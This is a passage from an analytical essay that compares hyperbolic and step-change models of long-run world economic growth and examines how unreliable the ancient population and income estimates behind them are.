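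This can happen even if ideas are getting harder to find. The economy in that simulation still tends to explode as long as φ, the effect of existing technology on further invention, is above −9. Roodman estimates a φ of −3 from Bloom and colleagues' American data when research is measured by spending. In Kremer's simplest model, a φ of −2 was low enough to stop the acceleration. Roodman's economy can explode at lower values because capital and skills can also accumulate and natural resources account for only a tenth of production. The preferred fit to world output implies a φ of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. Over the very long run, then, a given amount of research seems to have kept adding about the same amount to technology.

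### What the infinity means

Roodman lists several things missing from the equation that would matter near the singularity. Inventions take time to spread, but in the equation they spread instantly. The delay matters little when the economy grows by 1% a year but a great deal when it grows by 1% an hour. With any delay, output stays finite, though it could still become enormous. People would also change how much they save and invest as their circumstances changed. And production uses energy and materials, which the sun and the earth's interior supply only at a limited rate.

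To explore the last of these, Roodman added natural resources to the simulated economy. They grow by 0.1% a year on their own, and production uses them up. Their slow growth brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. The booming economy then consumes resources much faster than they recover, and output drops to zero almost immediately. Nobody in the simulation reacts to the shortage, and Roodman hopes that the scenario is unrealistic. Still, it shows that growth can accelerate for thousands of years under a simple equation and end in collapse without becoming infinite. Roodman concludes that the infinity should be read as a sign of instability. The world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could move sharply up or down.

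Nineteen years earlier, the geophysicists Johansen and Sornette had reached a similar view in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). They fitted hyperbolic curves to population, world output and stock market indices, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They compared it to a critical point in physics, where a material abruptly changes its state. The equations for a coin spinning to rest on a table also have a singularity, with the coin turning faster and faster, but in reality friction stops it first. They argued that friction and the limits of a finite planet would likewise keep human growth from reaching its singularity. Population growth had peaked around 1970, some 80 years before the predicted date, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. They took the peak as a sign that the transition had begun. They thought the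 transition might lead to ecological decline, to a society that values knowledge above material wealth, or to the settlement of other planets and a new acceleration.

Their date is less certain than the margin suggests. They got it by adding successively shorter waves to a hyperbolic curve, and without the waves the curve put the population singularity at 2078. The margin comes from refitting the curve with a few data points added or removed, and it leaves out the version ending in 1970, which disagreed with the others. Their curve for share prices put the Dow Jones index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020, but the index ended 2020 below 31,000.

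The idea that a change of regime is coming is also hard to test. Johansen and Sornette counted slower population growth as evidence for it, and faster growth would have fitted the original curve. Roodman's version partly shares this weakness, because either a boom or a collapse would confirm that the economy was unstable. Only a long period of steady growth would count against his version.

### The model as a forecast

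Roodman offers the model as an outside view, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. An inside view, which starts from the details of the present case, would put world growth at 2.5% a year or less over this century, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up. Roodman wants forecasters to weigh the two views against each other and does not claim that the outside view should take precedence.

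Even as an outside view, the 2047 date has a serious problem, because the model predicts growth from the level of output alone and ignores how fast the economy has recently been growing. The years left until the singularity equal 1/(B × growth rate), so the date also implies a growth rate. With B at 0.55 and the singularity 28 years away, growth in 2019 should have been 6.5%, but in Roodman's data it was 2.9%. On the same path, growth would be 8.7% in 2026, while the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1%. In the model, such a shortfall is just a run of bad luck, and growth should return to the faster rate straight away.

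With B still at 0.55, a curve that starts from 3% growth in 2019 reaches the singularity in about 2080, and one that starts from 2% reaches it in about 2110. But a single curve with this B can match growth today or growth before the Industrial Revolution, not both. The only way to lower growth in 2019 without changing B or δ is to lower s, which also lowers growth at every earlier date. At the output level of 1700, the 3% curve gives growth of about 0.2% a year, while actual growth from 1700 to 1820 was 0.5% a year.

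Adding newer data also moves the predicted explosion later. Roodman's median date was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019.

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the same foundation, asks whether world growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100 and gives a reason why Roodman's extrapolation may fail. World growth has sped up greatly over 10,000 years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. Davidson's explanation, which is close to Kremer's, is that higher output stopped producing more workers once birth rates fell. If this is right, Roodman's curve extrapolates a feedback loop that has since broken, and 2047 is not a sensible forecast unless something else, such as AI, replaces the missing workers.

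Roodman is less sure that population explains the steady growth. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Without a convincing theory of why growth should be constant, Roodman cannot rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the accelerating curve. But the American figures are weak evidence, because the United States, like Belgium in Kremer's example, can use ideas from all over the world. Its own population is therefore a poor measure of how many people's ideas reach it.

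## The step-change case: a few transitions between different economies

Roodman could not rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a pause on an accelerating curve. In the step-change reading, world growth sped up because industrial economies replaced farming ones, which grow more slowly, and the steady growth that followed is not a pause.

### Hanson's three modes

Economists often model growth within a single period as exponential, and historians often divide the past into foraging, farming and industry. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, combined these ideas by modeling history as a sequence of exponential growth periods. He fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BCE, most of them from DeLong's series.

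The simplest way to combine exponentials is to add them. A tiny, fast-growing sector inside a large, slow-growing economy is for a long time too small to affect total growth. Eventually it catches up with the rest of the economy, and the total then grows at roughly the new sector's rate. Hanson needed four terms for a good fit with such a sum, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first two terms represent foraging and farming, and the last represents industry. The 58-year term, which is the largest from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious meaning. Hanson thought it was there only to make the change from farming to industry slow enough.

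Hanson therefore tried a formula in which the speed of each transition can vary. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the formula gives the ordinary sum. When a is large, the total is close to the larger of the two, so growth switches suddenly. When a is near zero, the change is very gradual. Economists call this formula a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. If a is above 1, the modes compete, as farming and foraging did for land and workers. If a is below 1, they help each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

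| Mode | Doubling time | Yearly growth | Overtakes the previous mode | a for the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 | 0.094 |

Each growth mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson extrapolated this pattern to a next mode in which the economy would double in weeks.

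The 11.6% growth rate in the last row is higher than world output has ever reached in a year, but in this model the industrial transition was only half complete in 2020. Total growth in the formula is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted in proportion to x^a and y^a. This gives growth of about 0.5% in 1700, 1.1% in 1800, 2.6% in 1900 and 5.1% in 2000. The industrial mode's weight takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, so for the last three centuries, where the data are best, the best-known step-change model describes a smooth acceleration much like the single curve. Like the single curve, it also fits recent decades poorly, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. For 2026 it implies growth of 5.9%, nearly twice the International Monetary Fund's forecast.

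The farming transition is much sharper. The same calculation gives about 2,400 years, roughly 1% of the time a foraging economy took to double.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for this model, 1.8% for the four-term sum and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. These are probably errors in the logarithm of output, since no smooth curve could stay within 2% of output through the Black Death. The comparison is not quite fair to the hyperbola, because each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three. The hyperbola also had no random shocks of the kind Roodman later added.

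With data only up to 1900, the four-term sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the 37-fold growth in Hanson's data. The model in the table, which Hanson prefers, forecast only 22-fold growth from the same data because it put the industrial takeover in 2060. Both are respectable forecasts for a hundred years ahead, although Hanson chose the form of the models already knowing how much output had grown.

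The foraging mode has much weaker support. Hanson had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Steady growth throughout this era, by far the longest, is therefore close to an assumption.

Roodman objects to the whole approach because each term depends only on the date. Taken literally, this means that the beginnings of every later revolution were already present two million years ago and just needed time to become measurable. If the industrial sector had always doubled every 15 years, its output in AD 1 would have been absurdly small, less than a billionth of a billionth of one person's subsistence.

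Hanson suggests a less literal interpretation, in which a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may have more chances to stumble on a new mode. In both cases size matters, as it does for Kremer, but through thresholds, and the growth rate may stay flat for a long time before each one. Hanson also looked for something already growing at an industrial pace inside the farming economy, and found scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

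### What economic historians describe

People believed in a break in growth around 1800 long before anyone fitted exponentials to the data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition. His first reason is that most prominent economic historians describe one.

Joel Mokyr points out that the water mill, the horse collar and the printing press each transformed an industry, but progress then slowed or stopped. The improvements in cotton, iron and steam after 1760 kept going because practical know-how and science had begun to reinforce each other. Mokyr calls this a phase transition in which "the old parameters no longer hold."

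Robert Allen's explanation of the Industrial Revolution starts with prices. A trade boom had made English workers expensive, and England had plenty of cheap coal, so machines that burned coal to save labour became profitable there first. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, a review of Allen's book, gives the example of the Newcomen steam engine, which wasted so much fuel that it was profitable only where fuel was very cheap. Mechanisation then raised productivity and wages, and higher wages made it worth inventing more labour-saving machines.

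Christiano thought Garfinkel was inconsistent to distrust the guesswork in ancient population figures but take the idea of separate revolutions from historical folklore. Garfinkel called this a fair point. He answered that historians draw on much more than estimates of world output, but that their evidence is also far from great and they disagree on many issues.

The historians' accounts are also limited evidence for step changes in total output, because much of what they try to explain is the rise in living standards. Income per person can break from its earlier trend even if a single process drives total output, as in Kremer's fuller model.

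### Why Britain and not China?

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China had something like thirty times as many people and similarly advanced technology. If more people have more ideas, we might expect it to have begun where most of the people were. Yet historians usually find negligible technological progress in China in the same period. Garfinkel adds that historians are very sceptical that any country outside Britain and its close neighbours was about to industrialise on its own. A phase transition accounts for this fairly easily, since the new kind of growth can start in one place and spread.

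Kremer's theory offers a partial answer. Britain, like Belgium in Kremer's example, could use other countries' ideas, and Europe's population was much closer to China's than Britain's was. Singling out Britain after the event also makes the coincidence look larger than it was, because some small region had to be first and most large regions contain many small ones.

Christiano goes further and attributes the location to chance. In a model like Roodman's, luck shifts the date of a take-off by around 500 years, so a gap of a century or two between the two ends of Eurasia would not be surprising. Christiano suspects that China would have industrialised within a few centuries anyway, and notes that its population seems to have more than doubled between 1700 and 1800.

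Garfinkel replied that wider markets and the American crops, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat, explain most of that increase. According to estimates in a history of the Chinese economy, the industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the fast growth looked like a blip, but thought China had a good chance of another innovative period within 500 years.

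China had had booms before. Its population may have doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty, when it perhaps made as much iron and steel as Europe did in 1700. Historians call these booms efflorescences, and all of them faded before Britain's, which lasted. In Christiano's view they could be the ups and downs of a noisy curve, while for Garfinkel they suggest that a large, prosperous and inventive society could still lack something needed for lasting growth.

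I don't think the two can settle this from one case.

Either luck or a missing ingredient could explain why industrialization started first in only one place. That single start is also more relevant to Kremer's explanation than to the hyperbolic curve, which describes only the world total and would look the same wherever the factories were.

### Barriers, land and fuel

Modern countries' growth rates can differ greatly for reasons other than size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, though the two started with much in common. Bad institutions were enough to hold North Korea back. Garfinkel suggests that every country may have faced similar barriers before the Industrial Revolution, and that growth surged where those barriers fell.

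The analogy is imperfect because South Korea could grow so fast by adopting technology that richer countries had already developed, while Britain in 1760 had no richer country to copy on that scale. Removing a barrier in Britain would therefore not have had the same effect.

Garfinkel's more specific, physical argument is that farming economies had a soft limit on energy per person, which fossil fuels removed. Nearly all their energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Plants need land, and the amount of land was more or less fixed. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their energy or send it elsewhere, so a watermill had to stand beside its river.

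The timing of coal use fits only the later part of the acceleration. World growth was already rising between 1500 and 1800, and Garfinkel agrees that coal hardly mattered until the nineteenth century. Christiano adds that many industries sped up without relying on fossil fuels. Coal may explain why the British boom did not fade like earlier ones, but something else must have started it.

### A model that switches from farms to factories

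Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, show how steady technical progress can produce a sudden transition. In their model, people can make the same good on family farms or in factories:

farm output = A_F · K^0.1 · N^0.6 · L^0.3

factory output = A_S · K^0.4 · N^0.6

K is capital, N is labour and L is land, which is fixed. A_F and A_S are the productivity of the two methods, and both grow at constant rates that the model takes as given. Factories need no land, so doubling their workers and capital doubles their output, while the same doubling on farms raises output by only 62%.

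At first everyone farms. In each 35-year generation, farm productivity rises by 3.2%. The population grows by 11% per generation, or 0.3% a year, which is just enough to keep wages constant. The rental price of capital doesn't change either.

A factory is worth opening once its output is worth more than the labour and capital it uses. With w for the wage and r for the rental price of capital, this happens when

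A_S > (r/0.4)^0.4 · (w/0.6)^0.6

The right-hand side is the lowest cost of making one unit of output in a factory with a productivity of 1. It stays constant while everyone farms, because w and r do. Factory productivity grows by 1.2% a year even though nobody is using it, so it must eventually cross the threshold. The crossing requires no great invention and no change in the model's parameters.

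With these exponents, factories become worthwhile when an all-factory economy would still produce only 57% as much as the farms do. The crossing comes this early because the first workers to leave crowded land reduce farm output by less than the average worker produces, and because farms make little use of capital.

After three generations, less than 1% of labour and capital remains in farming. Output per worker, previously flat, grows at a rate that rises towards 2% a year. Population growth rises until the population doubles in a generation, then falls, but only because Hansen and Prescott build that pattern into the model from historical data.

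The model matches several facts about the two eras. English real wages were about the same in 1264 as in the late eighteenth century, though for a century after the Black Death, when land was plentiful, they were more than 50% higher. Output per hour in Britain then rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989. Land also became less important, as the model predicts. The value of American farmland fell from 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

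The weak point is how productive factories would have been before any existed. If that productivity had always grown by 1.2% a year, then a thousand years before the transition it would have been about 1/150,000 of its level at the transition, and no record could confirm or refute that. Roodman makes a similar complaint about Hanson's exponentials.

In *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020) apply the model to English data from 1245 to 1845. They set factory productivity so that it first crosses the threshold in 1745, so the model does not predict that date. Their more informative finding is that farm productivity peaked around the fifteenth century and then stagnated for 300 years, which gave factories time to catch up. They conclude that the transition could not realistically have come much earlier.

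Their account and Allen's both have a tipping point, but they disagree about the effect of wages, one of the main causes. In their model, a higher wage raises the threshold and delays the factories, which need labour as much as farms do. Allen argues that high wages led firms to adopt machines, because the machines replaced workers.

Hansen and Prescott suggest that China's stock of useful knowledge may have been larger than England's, but that institutions and policies perhaps kept its factories from becoming productive enough. That would explain why China did not industrialize first despite its size, but the explanation comes from outside their model.

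### A steady process with a visible break

Hansen and colleagues point out that Oded Galor and David Weil, in their unified growth theory published in 2000, try to explain technological progress itself, whereas Hansen and Prescott study only its consequences.

Galor and Weil begin with a loop like Kremer's and let parents choose between having more children and educating the ones they have. Education mainly helps people cope with changing technology, so when technology changes slowly, it isn't worthwhile. For thousands of years, parents spend any extra income on more children, and both the population and the pace of invention rise slowly.

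At some point technology changes fast enough to make education worthwhile. Educated people invent more, which speeds up technological change and further increases the return to education. The slow-growth state, which had been stable, disappears, and the economy moves to fast growth. As families get richer, they at first have more children, and later have fewer and educate them longer. The underlying process is continuous, but the changes in incomes and schooling would look like a change of regime.

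Jones combines the two readings differently in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). The model has the same feedback loop throughout history, but the loop works better when property rights and other institutions let inventors keep more of what their ideas are worth. In Jones's simulation, the rise in the share of output that goes to inventors is arguably the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth.

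These models make the choice between the two readings less stark, but the choice remains, because an economy just short of a threshold can look almost the same as one centuries away from it.

### Why everything changed together

More broadly, Garfinkel expects a break because farming and industrial economies seem so different. In farming economies, most people worked the land, and energy came from plants. Goods and news travelled at the speed of wind or animals. Nearly everyone was poor, uneducated and largely unfree. Many modern financial and legal institutions did not exist, many people despised commerce or did not believe in progress, and organised research played almost no part in growth.

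Christiano replies that a long list makes a sudden change harder to explain. If seven things affect growth and each changes at its own time, their combined effect changes gradually. A jump requires all seven to change together, and the list doesn't explain why they would. Christiano finds the earlier transition to farming much easier to believe, because total food is what people find plus what they grow, and growth could change quite suddenly once the second part became large.

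Garfinkel answered that we can believe the changes happened together without knowing why, and that historians do link them. In Allen's account, trade raised wages and employment in manufacturing, which supported literacy, and the combination of high wages and cheap coal made research worth paying for. Garfinkel admits that such causal chains are never entirely satisfying. Christiano responded that if growth had already sped up a great deal before the tipping point, a forecaster mostly needs to explain that earlier acceleration.

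In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes described how gradual change could look sudden in total output. Each improvement has a large effect at first, but the gains run out, as they do with tractors once every farm has one. Many such improvements in succession look like exponential growth, which is faster when they come closer together. The effect of each also depends on the size of its industry. A brilliant improvement in manufacturing would barely have raised total output in 1300, when most of the economy was farming. World output could therefore jump some time after the pace of invention had begun to rise.

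Roodman accepts that growth may well come in episodes. The hyperbolic equation gives the next change in output from its present level, but Roodman knows of no equation, or small set of equations, that does the same for a history of long plateaus and sudden jumps. Hansen and Prescott's model and Galor and Weil's partly do this, since in each a transition follows from the state of the economy, but each produces only one transition. To get another, a modeler has to add a third technology or a second threshold and choose when it begins to matter.

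## Where the ancient numbers come from

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman disagree about the shape of long-run growth, but they fit their curves to nearly the same data points, and most of the points before about 1500 are guesses. This suggests a third position, that we can't tell from the record whether growth followed one curve or a few steps. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* mainly defends this position. He leans towards a phase transition, but concludes more firmly that we know very little about growth rates before the modern era. Some supporters of the single curve partly agree. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Roodman's colleague Holden Karnofsky calls the fit between the past data and accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous.

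### The population figures

In September 1960, two months before von Foerster's article, the ecologist Edward Deevey published a population series in *Scientific American* that starts with 125,000 people in 1 million BCE and rises to a million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Such figures come from multiplying an assumed population density by an assumed inhabited area. The figure for 300,000 BCE, for example, assumes 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres. Kremer and Roodman use Deevey's numbers for years before 10,000 BCE.

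Roodman kept the older estimates because the newer ones were not clearly better. Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BCE comes from a similar calculation, published by Kenneth Weiss in 1984, that multiplies population density by area. But Weiss's density and area multiply to 9.65 million, and when Roodman asked about the discrepancy, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. If the density and area are right and the total is wrong, more people were alive around 750,000 BCE than in 10,000 BCE, and the steady growth of Hanson's foraging mode disappears.

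For later dates, nearly everyone relies on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were open about their methods, writing that they "haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Newberry (2023) points out in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* that for the time before 10,000 BCE, they relied partly on how densely gorillas live today.

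As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. They are suspiciously neat, with population doubling from 7 to 14 million in the thousand years after 4000 BCE and from 50 to 100 million in the five centuries after 1000 BCE. Kremer's fitted line misses by a lot in these periods, but with data this poor, neither a bad fit nor a close one would be much evidence about the theory.

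In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, a 2021 working paper that appeared in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2023, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane finds that McEvedy and Jones used several overlapping methods to arrive at their numbers. Where a country had an early census, they worked backwards from it. Elsewhere they estimated how many people an economy of that kind could support, or copied the growth of a country they thought similar. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but their series begins in 400 BCE.

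They also wanted the world total to rise smoothly. They defended their figure for AD 1, about 100 million below their figure for 1000, by saying it fitted "the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees" describes population growth. Guinnane thinks they meant growth at a constant rate. If so, they built steady growth into their estimates for the farming era, which favors the step-change reading. If they only meant a curve that gets steeper, they built in acceleration.

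Changing the population estimate for AD 1 can reverse the apparent trend in growth. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then to 1500, so growth seems to have sped up. If the population in AD 1 was really 50% larger, at 255 million instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed down. Christiano, who favours the single curve, conceded this point in the discussion under Garfinkel's post and added that the real error could easily be much larger.

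### Why the sources agree

Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date. Some economists have found this agreement reassuring. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, DeLong (1998) took the population figures from Kremer and wrote that another source would have done just as well, because nearly all the estimates were close together. The one exception DeLong mentions is an estimate for about 5000 BCE that is eight times as high as the others.

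But the authors took figures from one another. Angus Maddison, the economist whose income estimates most long-run series use, drew extensively on McEvedy and Jones for population figures before 1500. So did the compilers of HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which climate researchers use. The table shows the sources of the ancient population figures in the main series.

| Series | Source of its ancient population figures |
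|---|---|
| Deevey | Assumed densities and inhabited areas |
| McEvedy and Jones | Earlier compilations and their own guesses |
| Kremer | Deevey before 10,000 BCE, then McEvedy and Jones |
| DeLong (1998) | Kremer |
| Hanson | Mostly DeLong |
| Maddison | Largely McEvedy and Jones |
| HYDE | Mostly McEvedy and Jones |
| Roodman | Deevey before 10,000 BCE, then McEvedy and Jones |

If ten people independently estimate a quantity and each is typically wrong by 30%, their average is typically wrong by only about 10%, and close agreement among them is good evidence that the average is near the truth. But if nine of them copy the first, they all agree and the average is still typically wrong by 30%. McEvedy and Jones say their world totals resemble earlier totals largely because they tried to stay close to those figures.

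The series outside this family are not much better. The demographer John Durand graded Colin Clark's 1967 estimates from A to D. Most got a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a growth rate without any data for that time and place. Except for the figures for China, no estimate for before 1750 got better than a C. Jean-Noël Biraben collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. Newberry could not find the source of the United Nations' figures for the years before 1950.

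Researchers who work from separate pieces of evidence disagree much more. The blog post *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (Book and Sword, 2015) reports that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though they start from surviving census figures. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty. That range is too wide to tell whether the model or the population estimate caused the sixfold miss for the Americas in Kremer's regional test.

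The range of these independent estimates may therefore be a better guide to the likely error than the 30% by which the world totals differ. Errors for separate regions would partly cancel in a world total only if they were independent, and McEvedy and Jones often gave neighbouring countries the same growth.

All this makes it hard to accept very confident conclusions in either direction. For example, the ancient figures can't support the claim in Nielsen's *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) that population growth never stagnated, so there was never a transition out of stagnation.

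### Guinnane's critique

Most of Guinnane's paper concerns economists who use the atlas country by country. McEvedy and Jones gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and gave Kenya and Uganda identical populations up to 1800. In 35% of the countries they cover, the population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000. A researcher who treats these figures as separate observations counts the same guess many times.

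The atlas divides Africa into only 12 regions, so some economists who wanted data for about 50 modern countries split up its guesses for each region. One method gives every country in a region the same population density, and another divides the regional total in proportion to populations in 1950. For Malawi in 1500, the first method gives less than a fifth of the population that the second does, but for Côte d'Ivoire it gives nearly three times as much. With either method, all the countries in a region grow at exactly the same rate.

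To see whether this matters, Guinnane reran a well-known study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, which found that the potato raised population in the Old World after 1750. Without the split-up African countries, the estimated effect hardly changed, but its standard error grew by about half, so it was no longer statistically significant. Without any split-up countries, in Africa or elsewhere, the estimate was larger than before and significant again. The result therefore depends on which guesses one includes, but this doesn't show that the potato had no effect.

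Guinnane's most serious objection is circularity. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. Guinnane told Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, that a statistical model run on such data only gives back McEvedy and Jones's own assumption. Ashraf and Galor's finding that better technology led to larger populations is open to this objection because they took their population figures from the atlas. When Guinnane removed the split-up countries from their study, the effect remained statistically significant, but its size changed dramatically.

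The main defences of the data predate the critique. Ashraf and Galor wrote in 2011 that the atlas and Maddison's income estimates were unparalleled in coverage and widely regarded as standard. Guinnane answers that this only means nobody has anything better and everybody uses them. Nunn and Qian argued that random errors in the outcome variable make a model's estimates less precise but do not bias them. That is true of random errors, but McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones, so their errors depend on population size. They put Portugal at 900,000 people in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39%. Before rounding, their figures could have implied a rise of anywhere from about 20% to about 60%.

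Rounding matters much less for the world total, which they gave to the nearest 5 million. But they tended to assume the growth rate, and that affects the total as much as it affects the country figures.

### Incomes before 1820

World output is population multiplied by income per person, so an output series needs guesses about income as well as population. Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* has eleven benchmark years, and only four of them (0, 1000, 1500 and 1600) are before 1700. The table has no figures before 1500 for France or Italy, two of its best-documented countries.

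DeLong extended the income series back to one million BCE. From the early nineteenth century until roughly the Second World War, world income per person was higher when population was growing faster, by about $1,165 for each percentage point of growth. DeLong assumed the same relationship had always held, and used it to calculate income from Kremer's population growth rates. Roodman objects that DeLong took the relationship from an era when people were escaping the Malthusian condition and applied it to an era when they were still in it.

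DeLong's method also builds in part of the relationship between output and growth that his series was later used to test. It assigns higher income, and therefore higher output, to dates with faster population growth, so output and growth will rise together at least slightly in the series. An extra 0.05 percentage points of population growth, a large difference by ancient standards, adds about $58 to an income of $400 to $500.

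Maddison later published income estimates for some of the same years, and they differ from DeLong's in the direction of change as well as in size. The growth rates in the table combine each set of incomes with Kremer's population figures, so the differences between the rows come entirely from the income estimates.

| Source of incomes | Income in AD 1 | Income in 1000 | Income in 1500 | Output growth, 1–1000 | Output growth, 1000–1500 |
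|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | $467 | $453 | $566 | 0.041% a year | 0.139% a year |
| DeLong | $404 | $494 | $512 | 0.065% a year | 0.102% a year |

Maddison estimates that income per person fell slightly in the first millennium, while DeLong estimates that it rose by more than a fifth. The growth rate of output more than tripled after 1000 if we use Maddison's incomes, but rose by about 60% if we use DeLong's.

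DeLong has since changed his mind about the numbers. Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), a reprint, opens with his remark that it was time to update them. A later table in DeLong's *LECTURE NOTES*, whose figures he calls guesses, shows income falling from $1,200 to $900 between 8000 and 6000 BCE and staying there until AD 1000. (The table uses dollars of a later year, so only the changes are comparable.) In *WEEK 2*, a graduate course outline, DeLong (2026) describes early farmers as shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, and says that better technology before 1500 increased the population but did not improve lives. The constant $900 is a reasonable summary of that theory, but it was not measured.

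Roodman used Maddison's figures for income per person from AD 1 onwards and assumed $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between benchmark dates before 1500, he assumed that the logarithm of income changed in proportion to the logarithm of population. With Maddison's $467 for AD 1, this means that each doubling of population between 10,000 BCE and AD 1 raised income by about 3%. Ancient output in Roodman's series therefore grows only slightly faster than the atlas's population figures, and his fit to output before AD 1 is not independent of a fit to population.

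The rule also produces some odd results. From AD 1 to 1000, it makes income fall as population rises, because Maddison's benchmarks fall. Between 1300 and 1400, when population fell, it makes income fall too, from $551 to $541. Yet historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, as English wages did. Roodman points out this problem himself. The error is small for world output, but the rule gets the direction of change wrong in one of the few cases where we have other evidence.

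Newberry and Roodman both reviewed the income data carefully and made opposite choices. Newberry prefers the version of DeLong's series that omits an extra fourfold rise after 1800, which DeLong added to account for new kinds of goods. This is partly because Maddison's approach assumes that income stayed at subsistence level before 1500, and whether it did is most of what we want to find out. Newberry concludes that income per person had a single transition, around 1800. But DeLong's incomes are nearly flat before then because population grew slowly and the formula infers low income from slow population growth.

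More recent work hasn't replaced these figures. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has revised many countries' incomes. But when Newberry added up its regions, the resulting world income per person rose sharply around 1250 and then fell until about 1700. Newberry thinks this happened because the regions don't cover the whole world. Our World in Data's world output series, updated in July 2026, still combines modern statistics with the project's 2023 database and Maddison's own 2010 database.

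### What filling the gaps does to a test

Interpolation fills the gap between two estimates by assuming a path between them. It is harmless in a chart, and climate modellers need it because their models require a population for every place and date. But it can be misleading in a test of how growth behaved.

Suppose we know the world's population only in 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. That gives us one average growth rate. If someone fills in nine dates between them by assuming constant growth, the series will contain ten identical growth rates. An ordinary regression counts these as ten independent observations, so its standard error is about a third as large as it should be. Roodman left out HYDE's population figures partly for this reason, but many of the atlas's figures are interpolations too.

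The path assumed across a gap in the data also determines the growth pattern there. A constant growth rate makes growth look exponential within the gap and puts any change in the rate at the ends, while a steepening curve makes growth look hyperbolic. Either the step-change or the hyperbolic reading can therefore gain support from dates for which there is no evidence.

Interpolation also removes booms and collapses. McEvedy and Jones show England's population growing by 750,000 in the first half of the seventeenth century and by another 750,000 in the second. Historians who worked backwards from the 1841 census, using records of births and deaths, found a quite different pattern.

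| Period | Population growth in the atlas | Growth from births and deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% a year | 0.50% a year |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% a year | −0.07% a year |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% a year | 0.26% a year |

In the atlas, England's growth slowed steadily for 150 years. In the better figures, it stopped and then started again, shortly before the Industrial Revolution. If the atlas is this far off for a country with unusually good records, it has probably missed many larger swings elsewhere. Roodman's model estimates the size of random shocks from how much the recorded series fluctuates, so smoothed data will make history look more predictable than it was.

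Smoothing can go wrong in simpler ways. Before calculating ancient incomes, DeLong averaged each population growth rate with its neighbours. For AD 1, he took the plain average of the rates for 200 BCE to AD 1, AD 1 to 14, and AD 14 to 200, so the 13-year period counted as much as each of the roughly two-century periods around it.

### How large the errors could be

HYDE's compilers put the rough error in their population estimates at plus or minus 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700, 50% for 850 and 75% for AD 1. For 10,000 BCE, Newberry quotes 95% and Roodman 100%, which would put the lower bound at zero. The compilers based these ranges partly on the literature and partly on their own judgement, and did not say how likely the true value is to fall inside them. They also gave a second set of ranges, twice as wide.

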